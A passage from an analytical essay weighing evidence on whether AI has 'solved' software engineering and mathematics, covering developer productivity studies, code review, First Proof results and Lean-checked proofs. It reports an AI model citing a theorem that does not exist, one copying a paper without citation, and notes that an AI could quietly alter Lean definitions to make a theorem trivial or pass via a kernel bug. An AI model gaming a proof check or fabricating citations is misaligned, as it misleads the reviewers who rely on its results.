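times as much as before. That is 1.1 times as much if *f* is 9% and about 2.6 times as much if it is 61%. Cherny's estimate that writing code filled half his day gives a factor of two. All of these figures assume that prompting the AI and checking its code take no time.

The share of code written by AI can also rise without anybody's work changing. If a team still writes 10,000 lines a month by hand while its agents add 30,000 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI writes 75% of the code. The measure can also understate AI's contribution, as when an agent spends an hour tracing a fault and fixes it by changing two lines.

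### The rest of the job

Agents have the weakest record at deciding what to build and specifying it. Anthropic made the boldest claim to the contrary in September, when it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), but this is the company's own measure of its product. METR's staff, by contrast, found the evaluations that models designed for them borderline-useful at best. Many decisions also depend on facts that aren't in the code, such as which team owns Mastykarz's button.

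Agents run what they write, read the error messages and try again. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared them with chatbots in statistical programming for economists. Agents removed almost all of the "loud" failures, where a script doesn't run or leaves out results, but only about half of the "silent" ones, where it runs and returns a wrong number. If a chatbot's scripts failed loudly ten times in a hundred and silently another ten, an agent's would fail about five times, almost always silently. The agent is clearly better, but someone would have to check its results to notice most of its remaining mistakes.

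In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 77.8% of the 239 respondents said more code changes needed human review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source projects from AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI. The review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors classed as operators of agent fleets, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

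Good field data on deployment, maintenance and responding to failures are scarce. Narayanan and Kapoor think several stories about agents deleting companies' live databases have spread widely because such carelessness is unusual, but they also call the lack of data on poorly supervised agents one of the most critical gaps. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey in which the main bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo commissioned the survey and sells tools for finding the causes of faults.

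### A company that ordered twice as much

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests (accepted sets of code changes) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests.

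The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how their coworkers' output changed over the same months. For example, if adopters' output had grown by 50% while everyone else's grew by 20%, the estimated effect of AI would be a factor of 1.5/1.2 = 1.25. Their main estimate is a factor of 1.46. Only about 12% came as soon as a developer adopted AI, and the rest built up with use.

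The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate AI's effect because they attribute the steep rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

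The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Output rose by 44% in parts of the code created since 2022 but by only 12% in older parts, and the 12% rise is not statistically significant. This is consistent with the slowdown METR measured on mature projects in early 2025. The newer parts also use more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

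The company handled the extra code largely by changing its review process. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. Because the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, people still commented on about 1.7 times as many as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

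This didn't cause an obvious collapse in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix to the same code than with a new feature. Both measures could miss outages, or code that works today but will be hard to change in two years.

AI cost little money. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while output per developer grew by a factor of about 1.7. That is about $45 of added spending per added pull request, not counting other tools or anyone's time. But conditions were unusually favorable, with no limits on tool use and many new projects, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

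### From code to finished software

Users benefit only once somebody releases the software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure how AI tools affect each stage from writing code to releasing it. It matches each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compares their later activity. Developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone) did much more at every stage, but the effect shrank at each step toward a finished product.

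| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Multiple after adopting all three tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (individual recorded changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The 180% rise in coding activity that people often quote is the figure for commits, and the corresponding rise in releases is 30%.

The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But each month's new apps together attracted no more use in their first three months than earlier, smaller cohorts had. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Android apps and Chrome extensions showed similar patterns.

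Code review is the best-supported explanation for why releases have not kept pace with the amount of code written. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made people more productive at coding, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. Reviews took longer, and reviewers commented more and sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

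Demirer and colleagues describe the general problem with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other, much as extra wheels are no replacement for a bicycle frame. With their estimates, the standard formula for such a model implies that multiplying the previous stage's output by *A*, without adding human work, multiplies the next stage's output by

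(0.75 *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

However large *A* becomes, the result can't exceed about 1.59. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times, once for each step from lines of code to releases, gives about 9% more releases, close to the 10% that Demirer and colleagues measured. Even an unlimited supply of code would increase releases by only about 9%. The model is highly simplified, as they acknowledge, but it explains how such a large increase in code can have so little effect on releases.

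Agents that work alongside the programmer raised releases by 20%, about twice as much as unlimited code could in this model. So the agents must help with later stages too, as Demirer and colleagues conclude.

Coordination probably matters too, although it is harder to measure. A change to an old system may require agreement from several teams, which may partly explain why He and colleagues found so little gain in older code. Some of the gap may also come from counting releases. A project that publishes a new version every month could put three times as many improvements in each one without changing the number of releases.

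The flat use of new apps could mean that the apps are poor or that people have no time to discover them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. People have limited time to spend on their phones, so even excellent new apps might only take users from old ones. A program that automates a company's invoices doesn't face this limit, but the study doesn't cover software that companies buy or build for internal use.

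### Will deciding and delivering stay human?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models will not remove these bottlenecks. They divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering. AI has already cut most of the time from executing, so making that stage instant and perfect would change little. They expect the other two stages to remain for reasons other than the limits of AI. Once AI can make a kind of decision well, every competitor can use it to do so, so people move on to decisions that can still give their company an advantage. In delivery, customers and courts need somebody to hold accountable, and society can choose to keep that role human.

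They also argue that companies blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February, its founder credited AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap gave AI as the main reason for cutting about 1,000 jobs in April, after an activist investor demanded savings. The press linked 3,000 cuts at the software company Intuit to AI, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

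Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that file notice of a mass layoff whether automation contributed. More than 160 companies filed in the first year, and none said yes. By late May 2026, one company, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the notices. Companies may underreport automation's role, but in a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% said their companies had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% said they had done so because of AI they were already using.

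This is good evidence that AI had not replaced software engineers in large numbers by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence that it won't. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that employers are more likely to respond to AI by hiring fewer people than by firing current staff. In a Federal Reserve study they cite, employment of people with coding skills was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

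Agents are also moving into the outer layers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the reviewing within a year. Agents are also completing more whole projects, both in and outside software. Human Progress' *a significant increase in digital labor automation* reproduces results from a benchmark of real freelance jobs, in which human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The best agent at the benchmark's release matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of the projects, while Claude Fable 5 did so on 16.1%.

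The field studies also reflect older models and the time people took to learn to use them. The data in He and colleagues' study end in April 2026, and the newest model it mentions is Claude Opus 4.6. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot that compared this model with Fable 5. METR randomly assigned each participant one of the two models and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

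Nobody had to work without AI, so the design avoids the problem that spoiled METR's second trial with programmers. The result still comes from a single task with an obvious measure of success. It shows that a newer model can make people much faster at such work, but not that it helps them make better decisions about what to build.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people will always move on to harder decisions assumes that people will always make some of those decisions better than AI. That is an assumption about capability, even though they say that capability is not what protects these layers. Accountability is a stronger point, because a law can require a human signature no matter how good AI becomes. But making someone legally answerable for code doesn't determine how many hours that person spends on it. At the company in He and colleagues' study, reviewers each handled about twice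 as many pull requests, mostly by approving more of them without comment.

Full automation does not seem close on the public evidence. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but stressed its uncertainty about this. The outer layers will probably shrink more slowly than the middle did, but Narayanan and Kapoor haven't shown that those layers will stay as they are.

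### Does anyone have to understand the code?

Ewerlöf thinks a person has to answer for code that AI writes, because nobody can fine or imprison an AI. He writes that maintenance, reliability, security and similar needs make up most of the cost of software that companies run at scale. He also suspects that the people who don't read AI's code are the most confident in it.

Many engineers act as if they disagree. By April 2026, about a third of new pull requests at He and colleagues' company had no human review, and people approved about half without writing anything, though they may have read some of those carefully.

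The dispute is partly about values, since someone can want a human to understand a hospital's software even if this never prevents a fault. But it is mostly about what will happen. If Ewerlöf is right, code that nobody has read should fail more often, take longer to repair and cost more to change. The difference should be largest where a failure affects many users, spreads through a system or goes unnoticed, because he thinks people need to understand more in those cases. If he is wrong, agents should be able to repair and extend unread code about as well as engineers who know it.

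Evidence on the quality of code written with AI is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of open-source developers in which code that people had accepted without supervising the agent introduced security holes at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The developers had volunteered to have their sessions recorded, so they may not be typical. He et al. cite one study in which an AI code editor made open-source projects more complex in the long term, and a controlled experiment in which later developers found code written with AI no harder to change. That experiment doesn't settle the question either, because a person who writes code with AI may understand it well.

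Scientific American reports a concern that junior developers who rely too much on AI may struggle to understand and finish their own code. Ewerlöf points to flaws that people found in Claude Code's leaked source code and to Anthropic's frequent service problems. But a service whose use is growing this fast could have outages no matter who wrote the code.

A company could test this by taking changes of similar risk, having engineers study a randomly chosen half closely, and letting the other half through after automatic checks. It would then record outages, repair times and the cost of later changes for a year or two. The random choice matters because many companies already let some changes through without a human reader, but they presumably choose the safest ones, so comparing these with the rest would be misleading. The results could well differ between a photo-sharing app and a payment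 system.

### The weak, middle and strong readings

The weak reading is that agents can usually handle some common, well-specified tasks for less than a programmer would charge, and this is true. METR's 27-hour time horizon and the small amount that He and colleagues' company spent on tools both support it. Denying it in December 2026 is underclaiming. The main gap in the data is the cost of human checking, which companies rarely publish.

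Under the middle reading of "solved", agents must match experienced programmers on most professional programming, at a lower cost. They probably do so on some new, well-tested software, but nobody has shown that they do so across programming as a whole, and the small gains in older code are a reason to doubt it. The studies by He et al. and Demirer et al. and METR's pilot all measured people who were using AI. A company whose engineers use AI can double its output even if its agents would do badly without an engineer to choose their tasks and correct their mistakes.

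To settle the middle reading, researchers would need a random sample of real requests, weighted by the hours they normally require. Agents and experienced programmers would attempt the same requests. Reviewers who didn't know whether an agent or a person had written each solution would decide which to accept and record how long each review took. METR's maintainer study came close, but it used older models and human patches that the projects had already accepted.

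The strong reading, that AI does the whole job unsupervised and as well as the best teams, is false. ExpertCrowd-SWE shows that agents are still unreliable on hard changes, even when somebody else has decided what to build. They also fall short in less tidy work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI had tried six models on its own work tasks and none met its standard for employees. Epoch AI is a research group, so those tasks aren't a sample of software engineering. There is even less data on whether agents can choose the right product or handle a serious outage by themselves. It is too early to know whether they can keep a large system running for years, because Claude Code came out less than two years ago.

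## Is mathematics solved?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Aletheia tried 700 of Erdős's problems and found new answers to four of them. Less than a year later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. A low opinion of AI's mathematical ability may have been right in 2025 but be badly wrong now.

### Ten problems at a time

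First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, tests AI on problems that researchers have solved in their work but not yet published, so a model can't have memorized the answers.

The first round, in February 2026, was informal. The team posted ten problems, gave everyone a week and then released its own solutions without grading the entries. The rules barred mathematical help from people, but nobody enforced them. Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes a report that several entries seemed to come from weeklong dialogues with the models, and nobody can tell from such entries what AI would have done alone.

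*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter second round. The organizers ran four systems themselves, with no human help, and gave them 24 hours for ten problems. They had first tried the problems on several public models, which solved none of them. Thirty specialists then reviewed the anonymous solutions much as they would journal papers. A solution passed if it needed at most minor corrections, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

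On a problem about a randomly disturbed equation, one system impressed the referees with a correct proof that took a different route from the human one. On a geometry problem from Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially what it had to prove, and attributed it to one of Guth's papers, which contains no such theorem. Three systems solved a problem from Richard Schwartz by adapting his published proof of a related result, and one of them followed his paper line by line in places without citing it.

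Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* based its grade on the best system's six or seven right answers. That grade was out of date by October, when First Proof (2026) published its third round. ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines models from several companies, solved nine of the ten problems, two more than in June. GPT-6 Astra solved seven with a single attempt at each, two more than OpenAI's June entry. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the problems were new and their known proofs could be up to 12 pages long instead of eight, but the longer limit should, if anything, have made the test harder.

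Astra's ten attempts cost $36, or about $5 per solved problem. ProofCouncil's cost $1,888, so its two extra solutions cost more than $900 each. Even that is cheap compared with a mathematician's time. In June, the contributors of one problem thought that a strong graduate student in their field would need two or three weeks to solve it. Checking was more expensive than computing. In October, 30 reviewers spent two days on at most 50 solutions, which is at least 1.2 working days per solution, or about $1,900 at the $200 an hour that Ren assumed for experts.

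### The famous problems

In the same months, AI also settled problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

- In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the largest possible number grows barely faster than *n*.
- In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. It said that if a map given by polynomials changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then other polynomials can undo it. Others had verified the result by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.
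- In September, OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, which shows that the equations can "blow up", so that a fluid's speed becomes infinite.
- On November 20, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that it concerns the zeta function, a function that encodes the prime numbers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its nontrivial zeros lie on a single line. This gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.
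- On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4.

The last result is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Computers do this constantly. With the method taught in schools, doubling the width of two square grids multiplies the work by 2³ = 8. Since 1969, mathematicians looking for the lowest possible exponent had brought it down from 3 to about 2.37. Many of them expected it to be 2, which would make the factor about 4. With an exponent of 9/4, the factor is about 4.8, and no method can do better for very large matrices.

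In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) notes that mathematicians had also widely believed the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. A program that only repeated what experts already thought would have been wrong on all three questions.

Navier–Stokes and Riemann are both on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. OpenAI's September result covers a fluid with an external force acting on it, which the prize problem allows. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists it among the theorems that now have formal proofs. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced the stronger result that solutions to the equations can blow up without any such force. Terence Tao described their written proof as readable but incomplete, according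 to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). So as of November 20, AI had settled the prize question about fluids, but the stronger version was unfinished.

With Claude's help, Pagel counted how many of the famous open problems on Wikipedia's list were solved each year. From 2015 to 2025 there were about three a year, none with AI. In 2026 there were 13, including three that Wikipedia didn't yet list, and all 13 involved AI. No plausible correction to the list would remove a jump of this size, although the list is not a scientific sample and Pagel's 13 include a candidate theory in physics.

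### How much did people help?

According to Torres's summary of a Quanta Magazine report, the work on the Riemann hypothesis took months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore better evidence of what a strong number theorist can do with Claude than of what Claude can do alone. The human help could have been small but essential, such as noticing which of many failed attempts deserved another try.

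The origin of an idea can also be hard to establish. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI began working on Navier–Stokes after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this.

One objection to all such results is that AI companies publicize whichever famous problems turn out to be easy for AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer that people had for decades named this problem as the warning sign to watch for. He adds that forecasters a week earlier had expected a proof around 2035. This is a good answer about the choice of problem, but it leaves open how many other famous problems people attacked with the same effort and failed to solve.

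### OpenAI's October release

The best available evidence is the collection of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on October 6. They contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that an unreleased model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

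| Outcome | Number of problems | Share of those tried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solution or progress of any kind | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Solution of special cases only | about 100 | 2.5% |

The model made progress on 9.3% of the problems, including hundreds that nobody else had solved, and got nowhere on the rest. Skeptics and enthusiasts can both cite this result accurately, and the percentage needs careful interpretation.

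No one had solved any of these problems before, so 9.3% isn't comparable to a failing grade on an exam. Many excellent mathematicians never solve a well-known open problem. The figure also reflects only one way of using the model. Most problems got a single prompt, and each result took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of a ChatGPT Pro subscription. With more attempts or an expert's guidance, the model might well have solved more, though not necessarily many more, since Astra's repeated attempts at dozens of Erdős's conjectures all failed.

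The success rate depends heavily on which problems OpenAI chose. If it chose problems that suited the model, the rate on a random selection of open problems would be lower. The rate on problems that specialists are working on could be higher if OpenAI included many that nobody knows how to approach. OpenAI has not explained its selection. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier announcement gave a success rate of 45%, but neither rate is a general probability that AI can solve an open problem.

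Only 78 of the 372 successes, or 21%, were counterexamples, the kind of result one might expect from a fast computer, where the model disproves a general claim by finding a case that breaks it. Most of the rest were general proofs. The successes also include 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI. If all 500 were among the problems tried, the success rate on them was 18%, about twice the overall rate, so the model was not just solving minor questions.

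Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. These figures exclude the time people spend checking the solutions.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error, and 14 others had needed repairs by October 10. Leech and colleagues call this normal for research mathematics. The count covers only errors that people found in four days, and will be too low if most of the papers had hardly any readers. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the other prompts contained.

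Despite these gaps, the release is much better evidence than a list of successes alone, because OpenAI gave the approximate number of attempts. A year earlier, one of its executives had announced ten solutions that turned out to have already been published.

### What a proof checker settles

About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code. In Lean, one piece of code states a theorem and another gives the proof. A comparatively small program called the kernel checks every step, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

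Readers of a proof checked in Lean still have to trust a few other things. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, lists four questions to ask before believing that AI-written code proves a theorem.

1. *Does the formal statement match the one people have in mind?* Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean using its type of natural numbers, which includes zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean will accept it as a perfectly good statement.
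2. *Does the code compile?* Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He would not vouch for it until Anthropic had lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.
3. *Does the code prove that exact statement?* Somewhere in a huge collection of files, an AI could have changed a definition so that the theorem became trivial. A separate program can compare what the code proves with a clean copy of the statement.
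4. *Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?* In July, a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a simple procedure for halving even numbers and tripling odd ones. Lean accepted it because of a programming error, as de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains. An independent checker accepted it too, because its week-old version had a different bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

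The first question is often the hardest for AI-written mathematics. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium problems, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Lean's standard library, Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

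In the October release, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary of it. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining results would fail his tests, but when he wrote in November, nobody had run all of them systematically.

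The Riemann proof has passed all four. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) appeared a day after Alpöge's release. Mathlib already contained the statement, which experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines, and two programs confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under heavy human supervision. An error would have to get past all of these programs, so it is reasonable to treat the Riemann hypothesis as proved.

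Lean checks only the formal proof, which may differ from the written proof that accompanies it. Torres summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that finds such a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. If they are right, the formal theorem still stands, but mathematicians who study the written proof could be learning from an argument that nobody has verified. Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing no written proof, but that left mathematicians without one to study.

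### A proof that nobody has read

Alpöge says that a written version of his proof runs to about 60,000 pages, and that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A mathematician who read 20 pages every working day would need 12 years to finish. Alpöge suspects that most of those pages are unnecessary.

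The theorem is still useful. As Pagel points out, mathematicians have spent a century proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those now hold without the "if", whether or not anybody understands why the hypothesis is true. But almost everyone already believed it, and computers had checked the first 12 trillion relevant cases. Mathematicians had hoped a proof would bring new methods and new connections between fields. These are presumably somewhere in the 17 million lines, but no one knows where.

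Human proofs can be hard to verify too. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof, which doesn't work as it stands.

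AI's mathematical writing is weak even when the proofs are short. In First Proof's October round, reviewers judged only four of Astra's ten solutions to have adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative average scores for exposition. A nearly 100-page paper written with Claude settled an important question about the six-dimensional sphere, but Quanta Magazine quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organizers, calling it "so poorly written".

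### Is mathematics a stock of theorems?

The geometer William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that proofs matter as a means to it. He had learned this from his own career. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, but published them in a form that few people could absorb. Other mathematicians began to leave the field because they thought he was solving everything in it, although he thought plenty of good questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people how he thought about them.

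David Bessis takes a related view in his book *Mathematica*, describing mathematics as a way of reshaping one's intuition. On this account, the formal text is a tool for getting an idea into someone's head, so a correct proof that changes nobody's intuition only partly succeeds.

The obvious reply is that mathematicians now count as important only what machines haven't done yet. For decades, solving a famous problem was the surest way to build a reputation in mathematics, and few people said then that the solution hardly mattered. Some of the October reactions do seem to fit this description. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, wrote that some people were still claiming that the problems solved in their own fields were not so important. Anyone who makes this claim now should be able to show that they also made it before October.

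No one can accuse Thurston of this, since he wrote more than 30 years ago. First Proof's organizers also said in June, before the largest results, that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving conjectures, but they added that they had no concrete proposals for testing whether AI can do it. An enthusiast who counts proved theorems and announces that mathematics is solved is treating proof as the whole of mathematics.

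If an AI turned the 60,000-page Riemann proof into an explanation that number theorists could learn in a year and then use on other problems, it would be hard to deny that the AI had advanced human understanding. Until something like this happens, Thurston's view gives a good reason to reject the claim that mathematics is solved, but no reason to doubt that AI can prove theorems.

### How mathematicians reacted

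Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) shows how divided the field is. A group of mathematicians began collecting the reactions within two days of the October release. The contributors chose to write in, so their views may not be typical. Tim Santens had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Wu found that OpenAI's list contained almost all the major open problems in his field. He had expected this, but about a year later.

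Roman Sauer recognized an unusual trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions deeply creative. He warned his colleagues against defensively narrowing their work to what they currently regard as human qualities. Nicholas Williams wrote that "the end goal must always be human understanding", but he also felt that the era in which the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart had ended. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

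Henry Wilton was angry. He sees open problems as a resource, built up by mathematicians over generations, that gives a field goals and a way to measure progress. In his view, OpenAI used up hundreds of them at once, without naming authors, submitting to journals or explaining how it had selected the problems. He fears something like what happened to foliations, except that Thurston emptied one small field and OpenAI published across most of mathematics.

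A talk in September had provoked similar anger. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes how Ken Ono, who had left academia for Axiom, told about 150 students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer exists. They interrupted him at every slide. The same article quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect to ever again prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it".

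These people differ much less about what AI can do than about what ought to happen next. Wilton thinks the release could destroy his community because the model is so powerful. Specialists in formal proof also have mixed views. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" and is generally optimistic, but says that a rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. It would be a mistake to call any of them deniers because they dislike how companies use AI.

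### What is still open

Four of the seven Millennium problems remained open at the end of November. One is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. On December 3, Quanta Magazine described it as still open.

In September, a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) asked why a proof that P and NP differ shouldn't turn out to be a very long combination of ideas that people already know. Experts disagree about how close a proof is. Aaronson wrote on November 25 that he now feels "in my bones" that one is not far off. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog, said in December that he doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine".

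Such predictions warrant some caution. In August, Scientific American reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. This was a fair description of the public evidence until about three months later.

Open problems are also weak evidence that AI is worse than people at mathematics, because people haven't solved them either. But they do show that mathematics isn't solved in the sense of having nothing left to prove, as do the more than 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model reported no progress.

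### The three readings

The weak reading, that AI proves some new theorems specialists wanted, is true beyond reasonable doubt. A single October result with a checked proof would establish it, and there are few theorems specialists wanted more than the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who says in December 2026 that language models can't do original mathematics is underclaiming.

The middle reading requires AI to do at least as well as specialists on most of the open problems they are working on, and for less money. Neither of the two best samples measures this directly. First Proof uses only problems that a person has already solved, so the human score is automatically ten out of ten. OpenAI used only problems that people had not solved, so the human score is zero.

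A crude estimate of the missing human rate is possible. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events that have never yet happened, gives a problem that has been open for *T* years a chance of

1 / (*T* + 2)

of falling in the next year. For a problem that has been open for 20 years, this is about 4.5%, and for one that has been open for 80 years it is about 1.2%. OpenAI's model fully solved about 5.9%, mostly from one prompt each. If the typical problem on its list had been open for more than about 15 years, the model did better in a few hours of computing than the rule would have predicted for a year of work by everyone in the field. The rule ignores how hard people were trying, and OpenAI may have picked favorable problems, so this comparison could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

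The first half of the middle reading is therefore probably true of the best systems, at least for problems that have already been stated precisely. Pagel's count supports this. It is less certain how much work the answers take to check. When a proof comes with Lean code and a statement that experts have already vetted, checking takes very little work. When it comes only as a badly written paper, specialists may need weeks, and Wilton expects it to take months to go through the October proofs he cares about. A fair test would take a random sample of the problems that specialists plan to work on next year, give them to both the specialists and an AI, and record how much work it takes to check every answer.

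The case that mathematics is solved is stronger than the case for software engineering, where nobody has shown that agents match experienced programmers on most work. The statement of a mathematical problem usually specifies it fully, so the model doesn't have to find out what a customer wants. Nobody has to maintain the proof for years, either.

On the strong reading, AI does everything mathematicians do as well as the best of them. That is false, because AI still explains its results much less well than good mathematicians do. Nobody has yet worked out how to test whether it can choose questions and build theories as well as they can, so that remains unknown.

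## Are hype and denial symmetric?

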